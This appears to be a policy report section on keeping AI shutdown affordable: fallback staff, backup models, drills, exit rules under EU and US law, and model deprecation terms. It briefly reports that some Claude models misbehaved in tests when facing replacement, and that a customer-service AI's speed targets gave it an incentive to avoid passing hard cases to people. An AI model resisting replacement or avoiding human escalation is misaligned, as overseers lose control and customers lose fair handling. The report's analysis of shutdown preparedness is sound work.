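When an organisation depends on a faulty system, switching it off at once can harm more people than keeping it running. If the insurer switched its model off tonight, it would have about 12,000 unanswered letters within a month, some from families with burst pipes who need money for somewhere to stay. The abrupt shutdown would delay payment to nearly all of its customers, whereas the model wrongly refuses a few.

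An organisation may overlook this harm for the same reason that it overlooks the harm of continuing. Suppose that 7 of the 10 units lost each month on the fallback fall on customers who wait for their money. The insurer counts only the other 3, but it counts all the harm from the faulty model because it fears lawsuits. It would stop now, because it would expect to lose 108 units that way and 114 with a phase-out. The total loss to everyone from stopping now would be 150 units, 36 more than from the phase-out. A government that orders a shutdown may make the same mistake, because it does not have to deal with the effects of the fallback either.

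The best-known recent example of such harm comes from outside AI. In February 2024 the American company Change Healthcare, which handles payments and insurance approvals for much of the country's health system, disconnected its systems to contain a cyberattack. Pharmacies struggled to process prescriptions and hospitals could not get paid. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the following month, 74 per cent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. The company may have been right to disconnect, since the attack could have spread, but patients suffered because so many hospitals and pharmacies had no other way to do this work.

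Epic's sepsis tool would have been much easier to switch off. Doctors had diagnosed sepsis before they had the tool, and most of them still could. A hospital that turned it off overnight would have lost the alerts for the third of cases that the tool caught, though its doctors might have found some of those anyway. It would also have been spared the false alarms. In a hospital where doctors had never learned to recognise sepsis without an alert, even a tool that missed most cases might have to stay on while they were trained.

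## What keeps shutdown affordable?

A hospital can easily stop using an AI system that detects sepsis if its doctors still recognise the condition unaided. Most deployers cannot stop as easily, so they have to prepare before a fault appears. They can lower the cost of moving to another system, shorten the time needed to replace the current one, or reduce what they lose while no AI is running. Spending on one of these may not help with the others.

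### Lowering the cost of moving

The insurer could start by keeping its prompts and tests in a form that any model can use. It would store its sorting rules as plain text outside the provider's tools, along with a few hundred old letters and the reply a good clerk would send to each. It would also separate rules that state what the company wants, such as passing every claim above $5,000 to a person, from wording that only helps the current model follow them. To try a rival model, it could keep the rules, rewrite that wording and run the old letters through the new model.

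Reusable tests made later migrations much faster at the software company Tursio. Abstraction layers did not help the projects in Kim's study finish on time more often. Tests take little work, perhaps a day or two a month, but somebody has to keep them current. If the insurer launches a travel policy and adds no travel letters to the test set, a model that gets travel claims wrong will still pass.

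Contract terms can protect material that the insurer doesn't hold itself. *Digital Dependency and Key Considerations in Outsourcing Deals*, a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends agreeing who owns the data and how the customer can retrieve it, and securing access to documentation and workflows. It also mentions escrow, in which a third party holds the supplier's source code and releases it in agreed circumstances. Escrow suits ordinary software better than a language model service, because the code is of little use without the model's parameters and machines to run them.

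A large customer can negotiate such terms before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale, but a small customer that accepts a provider's standard terms online can rarely change them. The guide offers advice but no data, so it is hard to say how much these terms save.

### Having a replacement ready

A second model shortens the wait for a replacement if the deployer has already approved it, connected it and given it real work. If the insurer sent the second model 30 of its 600 letters a day, it would also need the second provider's written commitment to handle all 600 at short notice, and it might have to pay for that capacity even if it went unused.

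A spare that nobody uses can stop working unnoticed. Suppose the insurer had chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its spare in October 2025 and never used it. Anthropic retired that model on 30 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announces retirements on its website and emails customers with active deployments. Without an active deployment, the insurer might not have received an email.

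Switching to the recommended successor might not have worked either. Programmers often set a model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to zero, but Anthropic's newer models return an error when a request does this. The insurer's own changes could also have caused problems, for instance if staff had added the travel policy only to the main model's prompt.

Daily use would expose most of these problems while they affected 30 letters instead of 600. It would also reveal rarer faults than an annual test does. If the spare mishandles one letter in 500, a test of 200 letters will miss the fault about two times in three. At 30 letters a day, an error will occur about every 17 working days, although somebody still has to notice it.

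Some large banks have built their AI tools to work with more than one company's models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) reports that JPMorgan designed LLM Suite, a portal for more than 200,000 employees, to switch between outside companies' models. The bank's chief data and analytics officer said the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider". Goldman Sachs's company-wide assistant can use models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which the bank describes as protection against dependence on a single supplier. Morgan Stanley chose a close partnership with OpenAI instead.

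The banks' statements describe systems designed to allow a switch, which is weaker evidence than a switch made under pressure. Surveys have the same weakness. In January 2026, 81 per cent of 100 executives at very large companies said they used three or more families of models, but that figure includes models they were only testing. Another survey found that 11 per cent of teams had changed provider in the previous year. Both surveys came from venture capital firms, one an investor in OpenAI and the other in Anthropic.

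Each added provider brings its own security review, technical documents and data agreement. Costa says this multiplies the burden instead of adding to it, but Costa's examples are three reviews and three agreements for three providers, which is closer to addition. Each extra provider is also one more company that handles customers' letters and could leak them.

The insurer could also download an open-weight model, test it on rented machines and arrange in advance for a hosting company to run it if the current model is retired. Storing the model is cheap, but somebody has to keep the prompts and connections up to date. An open-weight model helped Hugging Face against its attackers, though one episode is too little evidence to judge how often such a copy would be ready in time.

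Contract terms that require notice and support during the transition can keep the old system running until the new one works. They do little when a provider fails suddenly or a government orders it to stop.

### When the automation itself must stop

Suppose a court rules that a person must decide every insurance claim, or tests show that all the leading models wrongly refuse claims written in poor English. The insurer would then have to stop using the second model and the open-weight copy as well as the first, and would need people to decide claims.

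The insurer does not need to keep all 36 clerks in reserve. It could bring back the three who now sell policies to answer letters one day a week. If each costs $60,000 a year in total, that time would cost $36,000 a year. They would answer about 200 letters a month without first seeing the model's draft. This would keep them in practice, and comparing their replies with the model's would help reveal its mistakes. A new clerk could work beside them to learn the job.

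If every model stopped, three clerks working full time could answer about 50 letters a day, so the insurer would need a written procedure that says which letters go first and who may approve an emergency payment. If one letter in 12 came from somebody with a burst pipe or nowhere to sleep, the clerks could answer all of those while the rest waited. The insurer would still lose customers, but it would avoid much of the worst harm.

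After a cyberattack in March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept many of its plants running by hand and on paper, reportedly with help from retired employees who remembered the old methods. It still lost tens of millions of dollars. The company was fortunate that those retirees were available, and a deployer that waits another ten years before returning to manual work may not have anyone like them.

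Drills show whether such a fallback works. The insurer could switch off the model for one product line for a morning, count the letters its clerks answer and check the replies. It would learn how much it loses without AI, which it otherwise has to guess. A drill delays some customers and uses staff time, so it makes sense to begin with a few dozen non-urgent letters. Later drills should be unannounced, because people who know the date will prepare.

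The best evidence for rehearsals comes from outside AI. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to find weak points. In September 2014 Amazon restarted about a tenth of its cloud servers to fix a security flaw. The restart affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers there, and 22 of those failed to come back, but Netflix reported no downtime. However, one server can replace another almost exactly, whereas a clerk replacing a language model would work at a very different speed and make different mistakes.

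A deployer can also withdraw a system's tasks in stages. The insurer could first stop its model from sending replies but let it keep drafting them, then limit it to sorting letters, and finally switch it off. If checking a draft takes five minutes and writing a reply takes half an hour, seven clerks could check all 600 drafts a day. Checking drafts would catch many faults with far fewer people than a full shutdown needs, although tired clerks may approve drafts they should reject.

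This works only if each task has its own switch. Programmers also have to decide what happens to half-finished work, because an agent that stops between approving a payment and recording it may cause a second payment when somebody restarts it. That takes extra engineering, which costs least when programmers first build the system.

A system is easiest to stop before it has taken on many tasks. Control Risks, a consultancy, describes advising a software company that was testing AI in its customer service. The system was fast, but its targets rewarded speed and gave it an incentive not to pass difficult cases to people. The chief technology officer paused the pilot before increasing the system's autonomy.

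### What the law requires

Several laws and government policies already cover leaving or stopping a system, but only some require preparation. The others are written on the assumption that a deployer can stop.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Preparation for stopping | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms | A tested exit plan for important services | Applies since January 2025 |
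| UK financial rules | Banks, insurers and designated suppliers | Tested exit plans; suppliers prepare for an orderly end | Supplier regime in force since January 2025 |
| EU Data Act | Providers of cloud services | No plan; customers get a right to switch | Mostly applies since September 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | No fallback plan; assumes that stopping is feasible | Main duties delayed to 2027 and 2028 |
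| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | A plan to discontinue high-impact uses | Agencies had to document compliance by April 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Federal purchasers | Contract terms against lock-in | Covers tenders from 30 September 2025 |

DORA is the most demanding of these. Its Article 28, as reproduced on the legal website Springlex, requires financial firms to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming service to clients. Exit plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. The law sets no single deadline for an exit. According to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, the practical test is whether important work can continue through the move. European supervisors also oversee some suppliers directly, and Leung (2026) reports that they designated 19 as critical in November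 2025.

A legal duty to test exit plans does not ensure that they are tested well. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) reports that early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found exit plans that were too generic or untested, such as a plan to "migrate to a comparable provider". Orbiq sells compliance products, so it benefits from such findings. DORA also concerns exit from a supplier, so an insurer could satisfy much of it with a tested second model and still have no clerks to take over the work.

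British regulators have similar expectations, according to Kiteworks' *Developing DORA-Compliant Exit Strategies for Banks*. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to test exit plans for their most important outsourcing, including exits after a supplier fails. A separate regime covers critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Only once the Treasury has designated a supplier must it prepare to end a service or hand it over in an orderly way. An AI provider does not come under the regime just because many banks use it.

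The EU Data Act puts duties on suppliers of cloud infrastructure, platforms and software, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. A language model sold as an online service probably qualifies, depending on the details of the service. A customer who wants to switch need give no more than two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the switch. During that time the provider must give reasonable help and keep the service running, according to *Chapter VI*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

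If a 30-day transition is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months, so a switch could take nine months from the day of notice. The customer can also extend the transition once, according to the text reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, but Deloitte Legal notes that they can still impose proportionate penalties for ending a contract early. The Act helps customers take their data elsewhere, but it cannot ensure that another model will respond to old prompts in the same way.

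The EU may narrow these rights. The European Commission has proposed exempting many custom-made services whose contracts predate 12 September 2025, along with smaller providers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the exemption would not cover basic computing infrastructure, and providers would still have to remove switching charges. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating in October 2026, according to BILL's legislative tracker, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

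The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend a system that may pose a serious risk. None of the three articles requires anyone to arrange how the work will continue once a system is stopped.

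In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will assess systems. The insurer's letters may fall outside the duties, because the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not water damage claims.

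The delay could encourage some lock-in. Systems already in use on the relevant date will be exempt from most of the duties unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In 2028, a company might be able to keep an old hiring tool unchanged without meeting those duties, but a replacement would have to comply, which raises the cost of switching for some deployers.

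The US government took a different approach in two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), covers "high-impact" AI, which significantly affects people's rights or safety. It requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue such a system when it performs inadequately, and to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum safeguards.

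An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must review each waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary. But an agency can more easily claim such an impediment if it has let its old procedures lapse. To get an exemption from the Pentagon's Claude ban, a unit at least had to show that it had no viable alternative.

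OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells agencies to address lock-in when they buy AI and calls for contract terms on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear prices. It also encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version when a new one performs badly, and to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

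### What providers can do

Kim's data suggest that longer notice from providers makes migration easier, but don't show by how much. Anthropic's notice periods have become shorter. It gave 189 days' notice before it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. It promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, usually about a year after release, which gives deployers more time to plan than the formal notice does.

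Old and new versions can also overlap. Claude Opus 4.5 will remain available until 22 January 2027, and its recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, came out in September 2026. That gives customers about four months to send the same requests to both and compare the answers, provided they don't leave it until the last week.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models the company serves. A provider could charge the remaining users of an old model more, and so learn how much they value the extra time. That would suit a bank in the middle of an approval better than a researcher with a small grant.

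In the same document, Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expresses, but it doesn't promise to act on them. Its reasons include that some users and researchers value old models, and that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. More speculatively, it also thinks models might have interests that matter morally.

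Preserved parameters make it possible to bring a model back, but they don't keep a customer's application running, because requests still fail on the retirement date. Anthropic describes preservation as a small, low-cost first step and said it was exploring ways to keep selected models publicly available after retirement. An open-weight copy is better protection for a deployer that needs continued service.

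### When preparation is not worth the money

A deployer can spend too much on preparing to lose a model. Suppose that losing its model without warning would cost the insurer $100,000 a month and that a replacement would take six months. Keeping a second model in daily use would cost $25,000 a year and cut the gap to one month, saving $500,000 if the first model failed. The second model is therefore worth buying only if the chance of such a failure is above 5 per cent a year.

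The three clerks cost $36,000 a year. If they reduced the loss from a failure by $30,000 a month, they would save $180,000 over six months. They would then pay for themselves only if the yearly chance of failure was above 20 per cent. With the second model already in place, they would save only $30,000 in an ordinary failure. The reasons to keep them are therefore the mistakes they catch in normal work and the chance that every model will have to stop at once, which nobody can estimate well.

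If the loss were only $10,000 a month, the second model would justify its cost only if there were a failure at least every other year. Many uses of AI matter even less. A marketing team that loses a tool for suggesting headlines can write its own or wait a week. It would be wasteful to give that team a second provider, with another security review, or to make it practise working without the tool. The company might do more good by spending the money on finding faults in a system that decides who gets paid.

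Small deployers have another reason to prepare little, because good models are plentiful and a backup chosen today may be out of date within a year. They may need only a short list of alternatives and a current set of tests. Similarly, DORA requires exit plans only for important services, the AI Act requires a stop button only for high-risk systems, and the American duty to discontinue applies only to high-impact uses.

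If most of the loss falls on customers, the insurer will buy too little protection, which gives a regulator a reason to require more. An insurer may also overestimate its fallback if it counts on hiring clerks or renting computing capacity that every other insurer would want in the same week.

A use that starts small can also become critical without anybody deciding that it should. Control Risks suggests keeping a map of where an organisation uses AI, what each use relies on and what would happen if access changed. The map takes some staff time to keep current, but it shows when a cheap tool has started to need expensive protection. In the insurer's first year with its language model, twelve clerks still checked every draft, so a review would rightly have found that the insurer needed no other fallback.
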